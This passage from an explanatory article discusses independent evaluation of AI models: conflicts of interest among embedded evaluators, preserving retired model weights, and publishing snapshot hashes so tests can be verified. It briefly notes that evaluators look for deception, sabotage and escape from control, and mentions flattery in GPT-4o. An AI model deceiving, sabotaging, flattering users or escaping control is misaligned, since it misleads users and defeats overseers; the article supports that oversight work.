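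Independence is harder to guarantee, since the developers choose their evaluators. OpenAI is giving Transluce computing power, equipment and workspace, but no other payment. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could still do honest work, but a finding that suited Anthropic would deserve more scepticism if it came from Accenture than if it came from METR.

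A larger obstacle is that these evaluators weren't hired to answer other people's questions. They are looking for deception, sabotage and other ways AI systems might escape control, and six people can't also check every published finding about medical advice. They also can't reveal a cause that the developer hasn't established, as with the flattery in GPT-4o.

### Old models and records of what was tested

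Comparing releases also requires access to the older one. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It has also kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying subscribers. Researchers normally have no access to its other retired models.

Storing a model costs far less than serving it to the public, so the obvious compromise is to store it and run it occasionally. An embedded evaluator could put another researcher's old questions to the preserved model and return the answers. She would also need the original system prompt, tools and serving software to reproduce an old result properly, so a developer should preserve those with the weights. Anthropic's promise to preserve models lasts only as long as the company exists, so a copy held by a trusted outside body would be safer.

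Even researchers who have the old model need to know which snapshot a published test used. Under one proposal, the developer would publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each snapshot as part of the model's identifier. It would run its system card tests on secure hardware that records the complete transcripts together with the hash. It would also deposit the snapshot with a third party, to be released on a schedule agreed in advance, for example once public models had become as capable in every risky area. After the release, anyone could verify the hash and the transcripts.

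With such a record, the o1 system card would have listed two different hashes, and readers could have seen on the first day that OpenAI had tested two snapshots.

Customers could not check the hash of a closed model themselves, because they don't have the weights. Secure hardware could confirm which snapshot is producing their answers, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically, without revealing the model, that a particular model produced an output. For a large model, these proofs take a great deal of extra computation.

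A hash also changes completely if a single number in the weights changes, so it can't distinguish a trivial update from an important one. A matching hash is more informative because it rules out any change to the weights, but it covers only what the developer included in the file. All three faults in Claude Code in early 2026 would have left a hash of the weights unchanged, so the record would have to cover the harness too.
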